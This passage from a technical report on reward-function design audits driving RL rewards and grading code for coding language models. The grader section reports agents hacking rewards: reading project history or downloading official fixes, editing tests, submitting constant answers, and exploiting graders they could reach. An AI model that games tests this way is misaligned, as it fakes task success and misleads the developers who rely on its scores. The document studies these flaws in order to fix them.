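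| Paper | Reward function | Discount factor | End of episode | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai (LeTS-Drive) | gap | gap | gap | |
| Chen (roundabout) | gap | gap | gap | |
| Dosovitskiy (CARLA) | | gap | | gap |
| Huegle (highway) | | gap | gap | |
| Isele (intersection) | | gap | | |
| Jaritz (racing game) | | gap | | gap |
| Liang (CIRL) | | | | |
| Min (highway) | | | gap | gap |
| Toromanoff (town) | gap | gap | gap | |
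| Wang (town) | gap | | | |
| **Papers with a gap** | **4** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

Some details remained unknown even after the auditors wrote to the researchers. Min's agent took one step per frame of a simulator built with the Unity game engine, and the paper's first author did not know how much simulated time a frame covered. The auditors assumed 30 frames per second and a one-kilometre route. On that route, their finding that the reward ranks a crash above staying parked holds for any step shorter than about 2.9 seconds, so it doesn't depend on the exact frame rate. The frame rate does affect how severe the collision penalty of 10 is. A car at top speed would collect enough reward to offset it in a third of a second at 30 frames per second, but would need ten seconds if each step lasted one second.

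### Small omissions in the reward function

Papers leave out details of their reward functions that look minor but can determine which behaviour scores highest. Wang's paper doesn't state what distance to the nearest vehicle the program records when no vehicle is within 20 metres. The researchers told the auditors that it records 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. This default produces the 7.5 points per second that the car earns on a clear road, and therefore the apparent loophole in which a crawling car outscores a fast one. If the default were zero, the fast car would score higher, with about 100 points for a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h compared with 90 at 11 km/h.

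The auditors also needed a reply to confirm that the speed v is in metres per second in LeTS-Drive's collision penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5). A reader who assumed kilometres per hour would calculate a typical penalty of about 24,200 points instead of 2,300, and conclude that the reward makes one collision every 11 km acceptable instead of one every kilometre.

The word "step" can also be ambiguous. Chen's simulator advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, but the agent chooses an action only every 400 milliseconds, and the program adds up four rewards for each choice. The time limit of 500 steps counts simulator steps, so it is 50 seconds, but it would be 200 seconds if it counted the agent's choices.

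The auditors seldom learned how the training program treated an episode that ran out of time, which their check does not cover. They suspect that most of the time limits only made training practical and that the programs correctly did not treat them as real endings. When updating its value estimates, LeTS-Drive discarded any trip that reached its two-minute limit. The audit's figure of −120 is a fair description of a parked car's reward under the formula, but such a trip never contributed to those estimates.

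### How far the result generalises

Ten papers, only one of them complete, are too few to estimate a reporting rate precisely. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, the true share of complete papers could lie anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Comparable counts for traffic signals, building control, healthcare, robotics or finance are hard to find. Reviews more often catalogue the rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, for example, charts how often each type of reward term occurs and labels the terms by purpose and by whether the agent receives them at every step. The chart can help someone choose terms, but a reader needs the weights and units to work out what a particular reward encourages.

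Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with incomplete specifications also tend to have worse rewards. They say this needs a broader analysis, which no one seems to have done. Their own sample shows no sign of a link. Among the nine papers in the crash comparison, the two whose rewards passed average 2.0 gaps in the table, and the seven whose rewards failed average 1.9. CIRL, the only paper with no gaps, failed the comparison and also has the oncoming-lane penalty that can keep a car behind a parked van. Nine papers are too few to settle the matter, but a complete description at least lets readers find flaws like CIRL's.

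### A missing discount factor that changes the best action

Isele's paper on crossing intersections omitted only the discount factor, γ, which the researchers later gave as 0.99. The reward is 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per 0.2-second step, so waiting out the 60-second limit for blocked views costs 3 points without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the same 300 steps cost

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁹⁹) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

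Suppose the car has a 75% chance of crossing safely. As in the audit, a crossing takes four seconds and a crash happens after two.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Crashes | −10.10 | −9.23 |
| **Sets off, with a 75% chance of success** | **−1.93** | **−1.82** |
| **Waits for 60 seconds** | **−3.00** | **−0.95** |

The paper left out its discount factor, which raises the break-even chance of success from 65% to 84%. This means the car should wait, although it should set off if rewards are not discounted.

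This paper stated its step length, but a reader who didn't know it could make a bigger mistake. If someone reimplemented the reward with the 0.05-second steps that *SECANT* uses in CARLA and still subtracted 0.01 per step, waiting for 60 seconds would take 1,200 steps and lose 12 points without discounting. Driving for two seconds and crashing would lose only 10.4, so a guaranteed crash would score higher than waiting. With γ = 0.99, waiting would score higher, because the discounted step penalties can never add up to more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point.

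### The unit of collision damage in CARLA

Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the collision damage term in the original CARLA reward a weight of −0.00002 but don't state its range or unit, though they do state that the sidewalk and lane terms lie between 0 and 1. The auditors did not mark this omission and assumed that damage was on the same scale.

The code that the CARLA team later released suggests a very different scale. Its settings file applies the weight of −0.00002 to three separate counters, for collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and anything else. According to a comment, the team trained the agent in the units CARLA used before version 0.8.0. The program therefore multiplies collision readings from newer versions by 100 to convert them. CARLA's *Measurements* page gives the newer readings in kg·m/s, a unit of impulse, so the older unit must have been kg·cm/s.

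The distance term supports this reading. The settings file subtracts 0.01 points per centimetre of distance to the goal, the same rate as the 1,000 points per kilometre of progress in the paper's formula. The researchers evidently converted the distance weight for publication but copied the collision weight without converting it.

As a rough example, take a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops:

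| Unit of damage | Reading | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction from 0 to 1, as in the audit | 1 | 0.00002 |
| kg·m/s, from version 0.8.0 | 25,000 | 0.5 |
| kg·cm/s, before version 0.8.0 | 2,500,000 | 50 |

The collision penalty was therefore probably about 2.5 million times larger than assumed in the audit. Crashing still scores far higher than staying parked on the audit's one-kilometre route, but the margin is much smaller on short routes. CARLA's easiest tasks have routes of about 100 metres, and a car that crashed halfway along one at 60 km/h would score almost the same as a parked car. But the released program cuts the throttle at 30 km/h, which halves the impact and reduces the penalty to 25 points. At that speed, crashing scores higher than staying parked even on a 100-metre route, so the audit's conclusion holds despite its mistaken unit.

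The corrected unit also shows that the penalty is smaller for hitting a person than for hitting a wall, because impulse depends on mass. The 0-to-1 scale hid this flaw. If the car at 30 km/h pushes a 75 kg pedestrian up to its own speed, the impulse is about 62,500 kg·cm/s and the penalty is 1.25 points, a twentieth of the penalty for the wall. The program's scaling fits this pattern, since it divides readings for vehicles by 500,000 and those for pedestrians by 100,000 before passing them to the neural network, presumably because pedestrian readings are usually smaller. A large penalty therefore probably does not explain why the agent has few collisions with pedestrians.

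Comparing published weights without their units can also mislead. SECANT's collision weight looks five times as harsh as CARLA's, but its unit is equivalent to kg·m/s, so the 60 km/h crash cancels out 2.5 metres of progress under SECANT's reward and 50 metres under CARLA's.

Anyone who copies the 2017 formula into a newer version of the simulator gets a different reward, because the units have changed. CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) announcement, published about four months after the paper, warned users that this change could affect their programs. With the printed collision weight, the penalty for the same crash is a hundred times smaller. The speed term is also weaker because speed is now given in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour.

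### What released code can leave open

The release of CARLA's agent answers the question about units only in a comment. CARLA's *reinforcement learning* repository contains the program that runs the finished agent, but according to its introduction, the training code "is not released yet". The settings file lists the learning rate, the reward weights and a setting that turns reward clipping off, but no discount factor, so it doesn't confirm the first author's guess of 0.99. The instructions run the simulator at ten frames per second, which supports the audit's assumption of 0.1-second steps.

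Without the training code, nobody can tell exactly how the reward measured progress. The audit describes progress along the shortest route, but the released program calculates the straight-line distance to the goal and caps it at 40 metres before passing it to the network. If the training program also calculated rewards from the capped distance, a car more than 40 metres from its goal would have earned nothing for getting closer. The cap may equally have applied only to the network's input. This repository would satisfy a rule that only required researchers to release code, even though it lacks the function that calculated the reward.

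General reporting standards don't close this gap. The widely used checklist for machine-learning papers by Joelle Pineau and colleagues includes a clear description of the mathematical setting and all hyperparameters (the settings of a learning algorithm), but it doesn't mention the reward function by name. It also includes the range of hyperparameters considered, but a researcher who sees reward weights as part of the problem rather than as hyperparameters may report only the final values and not the ones that failed.

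Knox and colleagues want papers to give the full problem specification and explain why the researchers chose it, partly because writing this down may reveal mistakes. Reward Reports, a format that Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends the idea to systems in use. Designers record in a document what the system optimises and why, and update it when the system changes. This would preserve the reasons that the auditors of driving rewards had to request by letter, but designers can describe their intentions accurately in a report and still specify a reward that contradicts them.

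### Failed runs in fifty repositories

Some omissions come from the software that collects the scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents built on language models. The researchers read the code in one fixed version of each repository to see how it handles events that can change a score, such as a crashed environment, an answer the program cannot parse or a failure in the reward function.

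None of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to its main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries the software drops failures without a visible count, in 11 it includes them in the score, and in the other nine it records them elsewhere.

How a library handles a reward function that fails to return a reward matters during training. Masters and colleagues found that Verifiers, a library for training language models, gives a reward of zero when the function crashes. TRL, another library, marks a missing reward as "not a number" in its version of GRPO, an algorithm that compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average across several attempts.

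Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three are correct, but the grader crashes on one of those three, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and an error. If the software records the error as zero, the average is 0.5, and training discourages that correct answer as strongly as the wrong one. If it leaves the failed attempt out, the average is 0.67 and that attempt has no effect. Either average, logged as the success rate, would understate the true rate of 75%. But a zero may be the right reward if the grader crashes because the model has written a program that never finishes.

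The audit checks how the code would handle a failure, not how often failures happen. A repository that silently drops one run in 10,000 follows a bad practice, but its scores are still reliable. The audit's criterion is also strict, because a careful user can find the failures that nine entries record elsewhere.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies, of varying quality, between pairs of programs or conventions. In one, the same language model scores 63.7 on a test of general knowledge with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. But the two programs differ in how they word prompts as well as in how they extract answers, so the model may have given different answers. Another compares how long two training libraries take on the same hardware, which is a difference in speed more than in reporting.

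Their tests on saved outputs are stronger evidence, because only the scoring rule changes. The largest change in scores was on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, which tests the use of software tools, changing the grader reversed the ranking of two models.

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each score. The card contains the rule that produced the score, a list of what that rule ignored, and the full record of every episode, including failures. The team has built the format into its own training software and released 21 examples, so it has an interest in finding current practice poor. However, anyone can check the cited code.

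If papers with hand-written rewards saved episodes with their raw readings, an auditor could recalculate returns with a different penalty or discount factor without retraining the agent. One saved episode with raw collision readings would also have shown whether CARLA's damage counter stopped at 1 or reached the hundreds of thousands.

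## Audits of the grading code used to train language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write software also gets its reward from a program, usually called a grader or verifier. The grader runs tests on the model's work or compares the model's answer with a stored one. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *LEGO-RL*. Each task consists of a problem statement, a copy of a software project and a grader. The model reads and edits files until it stops, and the grader then returns 1 if the project passes its tests and 0 otherwise. That number is the whole reward for the episode, so a mistake in the tests is a mistake in the reward function.

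The training method affects how much each mistake matters. Like GRPO, LEGO-RL compares several attempts at each task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. Suppose one of eight attempts passes without solving the task and the other seven fail. The false pass has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If seven of the eight passed, each pass would have an advantage of only 0.4. A false pass therefore has the largest effect on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

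*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that most rewards came from running code. It recommends such rewards wherever tests exist, because alternatives such as textual similarity to a reference solution can reward code that doesn't work. It associates reward hacking with learned judges of quality, and lists only sparse feedback and cost as recurring problems for rewards based on tests. Audits published in 2026 also found plenty of hacking with test-based rewards.

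### Who inspected which graders

In two of the audits, developers examined their own training systems. Du and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, list six ways rewards went wrong while they built LEGO-RL. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, most of which their company, General Reasoning, had written. They confirmed each defect in the raw logs before acting on it. They report how many code repositories needed a fix, which gives little indication of how many rewards were wrong.

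The remaining audits examined other people's graders. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model for wrong solutions that pass the tests, then compared their behavior with that of the official solutions.

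| Audit | Main material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 tasks that use a command line | 331 hackable tasks |
| Rajan | 49 bug-fixing tasks, plus training data and newer benchmarks | 11 hackable tasks with one attacker, 28 or 29 with a stronger one |
| Du and colleagues | Their own training runs and a pool of 36,884 candidate tasks | Six kinds of failure |
| Zarov and colleagues | 147 training environments | 305 fixes in 114 repositories |

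A task is hackable if an agent can pass it without doing what it requires. Bercovich and colleagues' figures put the share of hackable tasks at 17.8%. A follow-up by the same group, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, are hackable. Because some of the benchmarks share tasks, the total includes 108 duplicates, which were removed only from the count of hackable tasks. Removing them from the total as well raises the rate to 17.4%.

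### Answers within the agent's reach

The most widespread defect in Zarov and colleagues' environments was that they gave the agent part of the answer, which happened in 60 repositories, usually through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a result. Another 14 repositories had solutions that the agent could recover from files, the project's history or the internet, or graders that relied on files the agent could change. MiMo, a public collection of coding tasks, had the same problem: 519 of its 2,698 tasks (19%) still contained the finished implementation.

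Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured how often agents took these shortcuts. Agents read the project's version history, which may contain the official fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. They downloaded the fix at a rate of 1.9% and edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. Programmers read version histories and edit tests for honest reasons too, so these rates may overstate cheating.

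When researchers blocked one shortcut, agents often found another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from a set of tasks called OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

Language models can memorise the answers to some tasks during their earlier training on text. This may be why, in an environment about betting on past cricket matches, the agent won 61.8% of its bets when well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Deleting files can't remove memorised answers, so in a similar environment about insuring against storms, the developers altered the historical storms to make the seasons unrecognisable.

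### Tests that accept wrong work

Tests check a limited number of cases, so a program can pass them all without doing the job. Bercovich and colleagues classified 2,243 of their 3,632 successful hacks (62%) as solutions that pass but contain no real logic, and 529 as reading the grader's code or an answer key. A hack could belong to more than one category.

Rajan measured this problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The sample covers only two projects because it was the first 50 tasks in the benchmark's order, minus one whose official fix didn't work in the test setup. The attacking model proposed up to three patches (sets of code changes) per task. For the patches that passed, another model wrote a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the official fix.

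| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the official fix | Tasks where it differs on a case described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column of rates is stricter because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The measured hackability of the same 49 graders can therefore be 8% or 58%, depending on the attacker and the criterion. The last row is probably the most relevant to training with a model of that strength, because a model in training doesn't normally have access to the official fix.

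The comparison with the official fix also corrected Rajan's earlier result. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) were hackable, but on three of them every passing patch was the official fix. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it, perhaps because fixing the bug was the shortest way to pass or because the model remembered the answer.

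Bercovich and colleagues used a language model and spot checks by hand to separate hacks from honest solutions, and did not make this comparison. Zhong and colleagues report that the judging model classified 75% of passing attempts as hacks, and that manual checks of the first 49 affected environments found no false positives. If those 49 had been a random sample, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 6%. Even so, most of the 331 tasks are very likely hackable.

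### How often training rewards wrong work

All these rates come from models that were told to cheat. To find out how often tests reward wrong work in ordinary use, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a set of 5,016 successful attempts that had been used to train a coding model. Researchers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that Rajan ran alongside the official fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and most of the remaining differences to be harmless. Two reviewing models agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and at least one of them called 10.5% wrong. The sample left out patches identical to the official fix, so the share of wrong patches among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower.

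Two other training sets had error rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. One wrong patch left a login service without some of its security checks, and another shared a web cookie with subdomains that a setting was supposed to exclude. No person reviewed these cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it seems safe to say that a few per cent of the rewarded patches were wrong.

DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, also shows a gap between the wrong patches that tests would accept and those that models submit. A model instructed to attack the benchmark found hacks for 9 of 112 tasks (8%), while Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among the 1,344 that had passed for five leading models (0.9%). The first figure counts tasks and the second counts patches, and both are lower bounds. Training could increase the share of wrong patches, because each one that passes makes similar patches more likely.

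### Scores for constant answers and guesses

Some graders give a high score to submissions that return the same answer for every input. Zarov and colleagues fixed this flaw in 16 repositories. In one, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that reported an error for every input scored 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

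A grader can also give no reward for constant answers but still reward guessing. One environment asked agents to accept valid cryptographic data and reject invalid data. Its grader multiplied the share of valid items accepted, p, by the share of invalid items rejected, q. The developers' remedies for such environments include scoring with Youden's J, p + q − 1.

| Strategy | p | q | p × q | p + q − 1 |
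|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the old formula, a simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times the score of a partly working reference program. An auditor can find this defect from the formula, without training an agent.

### Tests that reject correct work

Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified that found the opposite error. Tests rejected correct solutions in at least 82 (59.4%) of 138 tasks that models often failed. Those 82 are about one in six of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Such errors are most likely in tasks that models often fail, so the rate among the other tasks is probably much lower.

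Zarov and colleagues fixed incorrect grading or broken tasks in 34 repositories. The problems included swapped arguments, errors of scale, wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could pass. Some public environments also had broken tasks. In one, TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked a program they needed.

Attempts to close loopholes can make grading code reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known hacks, and 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly (61.9%) failed on the official fix. Another model judged whether the new tests worked. Rajan could check 61 of its favourable verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. In the clearest comparison, the judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

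Zhong and colleagues use three models to repair graders. One attacks the grader, one patches it, and one tries to solve the task honestly, so that the system can discard a patch that blocks honest work. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, this reduced the success rate of known attacks from 62% to 0%. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest solver with a single reference solution, and one of the resulting patches also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that the reference didn't use. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate of known attacks fell only from 50% to 39%.

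### Scores that don't depend on the agent

In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the grader applied the official fix, so an agent could pass without doing anything. On a benchmark, this would inflate every model's score. It should do less harm in LEGO-RL's training, because if every attempt receives a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the main harm is wasted computing time.

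Failures that affect only some attempts are worse. Du and colleagues list graders that need an internet connection and projects that were not fully built, but give no rates for either. Zarov and colleagues note that the resulting false zeros often depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, if thorough testing uses more memory and the environment crashes when memory runs out, the agent learns to test less. In 49 repositories, Zarov and colleagues fixed faults that could end a session early.

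Du and colleagues exclude attempts that end in a technical failure, which made up between 2.4% and 7.1% of the total, depending on the software that ran the agent. Counting these failures as zeros can distort a model's score. In four tests of the same untrained model, scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when the failures counted as zeros and by up to 0.8 points when they were excluded.

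### Comparison with driving and robotics rewards

Several of these flaws also occur in older reward functions. Giving most of the points for a constant answer is like giving a simulated ant 1,000 points for standing still. Zarov and colleagues found rewards that increased with the number of tool calls, which is the same mistake as rewarding a gridworld agent for every step forward. The errors of scale are similar to the one in CARLA's collision penalty. Tests that don't check security resemble driving rewards with no term for passenger comfort.

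Problems with shaping and weights are less common when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, because it contains no hints and nothing to weigh. They return when researchers combine several signals. Masud and colleagues found that papers often used fixed weighted sums and rarely reported putting the signals on a common scale first. They recommend reporting how much the results depend on the weights and not letting any other signal make up for failed tests. The driving auditors could have used the same rule, since most of the rewards they studied let progress make up for a crash.

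Leaked answers are a new problem because a coding task usually has a finished solution, which its author needed to write or check the tests. A driving simulator contains no such solution for a car to copy. Coding agents can also run commands on the computer where their work is tested, so they might be able to read or change the program that calculates their reward, which a simulated car cannot do. Zarov and colleagues therefore assume that an agent will use any access it has, and they keep reference answers on a separate server.

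### Finding defects in training logs

Zarov and colleagues could look for flaws in the work of agents that sought high rewards all day, whereas the driving auditors had to imagine trips that might expose a flaw. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They searched the logs for suspicious commands, impossible rewards and technical failures. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning points. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the agent's work and checked what it did. They report that they first found many types of defect this way, not in code review.

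Agents may have been rewarded for a hack before anyone finds it, and logs don't show clearly when a hack has occurred unless researchers know in advance what to look for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) addresses this by planting known loopholes in tasks and recording when an agent uses them. This gives reliable counts for the planted loopholes but no information about others. The loopholes are planted in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks after community review. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed in the previous version, and the revision had fixed none of the faults that let them pass.

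Direct tests of the grader can find defects that agents miss. Rajan took correct results for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, then ran the graders on the damaged versions. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and models told to attack the same tasks had exploited none of these five. Like the hand calculations in the driving audits, this method requires no training run, and it can be automated.

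Automatic selection of training tasks may also favour hackable ones. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that a model passed in one, two or three of four attempts, which is useful for removing graders that always pass or always fail. But if a task is too hard to solve honestly and the model hacks it on a quarter of its attempts, the chance of one to three passes is 1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴, or about 68%, so the filter would probably keep the task as suitably difficult. Zarov and colleagues' system trains more on environments where rewards are changing fastest. If agents discover a new hack and rewards rise, the system will probably train them more in that environment until someone notices.

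## Flaws that a restricted language would have prevented or exposed

The audits found most flaws because a person read the code, did some arithmetic or noticed odd behaviour in a trained agent. If designers wrote rewards in a restricted specification language, a program could do part of this work before training starts. Three questions show how much it could do about a given flaw:

- Can a designer still write the flaw down? If the language has no way to express it, the flaw is unwritable.
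- Would the language's checker refuse the specification, as a compiler refuses a program with a missing bracket? If so, the flaw is rejected.
- Would a cheap analysis, one that needs no training run, reveal it? If so, the flaw is exposed, and the designer decides what to do about it.

No published study seems to have rewritten existing rewards in a restricted language and counted the flaws that disappeared. Papers that introduce reward languages mostly measure how well agents learn. The judgments below are therefore untested and come from comparing the languages' definitions with the audited rewards.

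### What existing reward languages offer

A reward machine is a diagram with a finite number of states, which act as the reward function's memory. For example, a taxi might have to collect a passenger and drive to a station. The machine starts in the state "empty", and a pickup moves it to "occupied". Reaching the station while occupied gives 1 point and ends the task. Because the diagram is finite, a tool can go through every combination of state and event.

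*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a proposal by Camacho and colleagues to let designers write in whichever language they prefer and translate the result into a reward machine. A single checker could then work for several languages. But a reward machine may attach any reward function to a state, including arbitrary Python code, and a tool that can analyse the machine's states and transitions cannot necessarily analyse that code.

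Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, start from temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "eventually reach the target" or "always avoid the obstacle". In their language, SPECTRL, a robot's task might read:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

The robot has to reach q and then p, without entering region O or running out of fuel. Designers can also use "or" to offer a choice between tasks, but the grammar doesn't allow numeric weights. A compiler turns the formula into a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but can also store numbers, such as the lowest fuel level so far. The compiler then generates the reward, including partial credit for progress. Agents trained this way succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task in the paper's benchmark.

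*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) uses a smaller language and generates rewards from it with a method called HPRS. Each requirement begins with one of four words. "Ensure" introduces a safety condition that must always hold, "achieve" a target to reach once, "conquer" a target to reach and keep, and "encourage" a comfort condition that should hold as often as possible. Each task has exactly one target. Safety always takes priority over the target, and the target over comfort, so designers set no weights. In one example, a car must complete a lap without touching the walls and is encouraged to stay near the centre of the track and within a speed range.

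Newer languages can express more. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a language built for checking programs as they run, and cites versions of reward machines with counters and stacks. With a counter, a designer can require a robot to deliver as many parcels as it collected. But if the counter has no upper limit, the memory is no longer finite, so a tool can't check every case by listing them.

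Other useful features would have to come from outside reinforcement learning. F#, a general-purpose programming language, lets programmers attach units to numbers and rejects code that adds metres to seconds. Compilers for functional languages warn when a list of cases is incomplete. Configuration formats can have required fields, and a program won't start if one is missing. Programmers write software tests to state what should be true of a result, and a reward designer could state in the same way that a parked car should score higher than a crash. None of the three languages described above has all these features.

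### The verdicts

The table assumes a language that combines the features above.

| Flaw | Found in | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed or missing units | CARLA's collision weight; the electric-car charging project | Rejected | Every measurement and weight needs a unit |
| Behaviour with no defined reward | Bug reports | Rejected | The cases must cover the whole range |
| Final potential not zero | Bug reports | Unwritable | The designer writes the potential and the compiler does the rest |
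| Shaping mixed with the task reward | Driving audit | Unwritable if the designer labels terms correctly | Shaping has its own block, which accepts only potentials |
| Missing termination rule, discount factor or step length | Driving audit | Rejected | These fields are required |
| A crash scores higher than staying parked | Driving audit | Exposed | The weights fail an inequality |
| Reward valid only in some layouts | Hungry Thirsty experiment | Exposed | The weights fail the inequality for one layout |
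| Reward loops | Rewards written by a language model | Exposed | A cycle in the diagram has a positive total |
| Reward that is always zero | AntMaze's version history | Exposed | Success and failure have the same return |
| Duplicated terms | Driving audit | Partly exposed | Only some duplicates read the same measurement |

### Flaws the language would stop

Units matter most where programs pass numbers to each other. In the electric-car charging project, a reward function that declared its input in metres would have rejected the distance that another part of the program had already rescaled. Units also protect a reward when the simulator changes. When CARLA switched from km/h to metres per second, the reward for reaching 60 km/h fell from 3 points to 0.83 for anyone who kept the old weight. A weight written as "0.05 points per km/h" would convert automatically.

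If the time penalty in the intersection reward also had units, such as 0.05 points per second, it would not change with the step length.

SPECTRL could itself use a check on units. Its reward for a finished task is the smallest of several scores, including the lowest fuel level and 1 minus the distance from each target. Suppose a robot passes 0.6 metres from the centre of each target, stays two metres from the obstacle and finishes with 0.1 litres of fuel. The smallest score is 0.1, for fuel. If the program measures fuel in millilitres, the fuel score becomes 100 and the smallest score is 0.4, for distance. The task counts as completed either way, but the agent increases its reward by saving fuel when the unit is litres and by passing closer to the targets when it is millilitres.

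However, checking units can't reveal that a weight is too small. Once the weights are in points per metre, points per second and so on, every weighted term is in points, and the checker will accept any sum of those terms, whatever the size of the weights.

*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), the larger of the two fault taxonomies, lists as a fault rewards that do not cover the whole range of behaviour. In the parking example, a checker would report that the reward is undefined for distances from one to five metres. The designer might then write "otherwise 0", but that decision would at least be visible. SPECTRL avoids the gap because every completed run either satisfies a formula or does not.

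Thomas and colleagues studied programmers who mostly relied on existing implementations of learning algorithms, and still found two reports of a final potential that was not set to zero. A compiler could prevent this fault by taking only the potential as input and generating the shaping reward itself. HPRS generates its shaping reward, but its published formula, Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), has no exception for the last step.

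In the lap example, the HPRS potential Ψ is 0 after a crash. Otherwise, it is the sum of 1 for safety, the share of the lap completed, and that share multiplied by the comfort score. With five comfort conditions, the comfort score is at most 5. A car at the start has a potential of 1. The table assumes that a moving car meets every comfort condition and that the time limit counts as a true ending.

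| Outcome | Task reward alone | With the published shaping | With a final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stays at the start until time runs out | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Is halfway round when time runs out | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Completes the lap | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Suppose the car can either drive slowly and run out of time halfway, or drive fast, completing the lap 40% of the time and crashing halfway otherwise. Under the task reward alone, driving fast is better, scoring 0.4 against 0. With the published shaping, driving fast scores 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 and driving slowly scores 3, so the shaping has changed the best policy, although Berducci and colleagues state that it can't. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It also removes the only thing that made a crash score lower than staying at the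 start, so the designer would have to put that preference in the task reward.

Languages can also keep shaping apart from the task reward, as HPRS does. In the driving audit, none of the eight focus papers that used shaping made this separation. In a language with a separate block for each, a designer could put a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane under shaping, where it couldn't change the best policy. Putting it under the task reward would mean claiming that passengers value the centre of the lane for its own sake, which a reviewer could judge even though the checker couldn't. SPECTRL leaves the designer less to decide because its compiler generates the partial credit, but its guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged covers only deterministic environments.

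HPRS derives the termination rule from the requirements, so the rule cannot be missing. An episode ends when the car breaks a safety condition, reaches its target or runs out of time. SPECTRL tasks have a fixed time horizon and aim for the highest probability of success, so they need no discount factor. A language for ordinary weighted rewards would need mandatory fields instead. These would have supplied most of the missing details that the auditors obtained by letter, if researchers had published the specification file and not just a formula copied from it.

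### Flaws that analysis would expose

Most of the audited driving rewards are weighted sums of measured quantities. The return of a trip is then also a weighted sum:

G = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …

Each X is the total of one quantity over the trip, such as metres driven, and each w is its weight. Requiring a parked car to score higher than a crash gives a linear inequality in the weights:

w₁(X₁ parked − X₁ crash) + w₂(X₂ parked − X₂ crash) + … > 0

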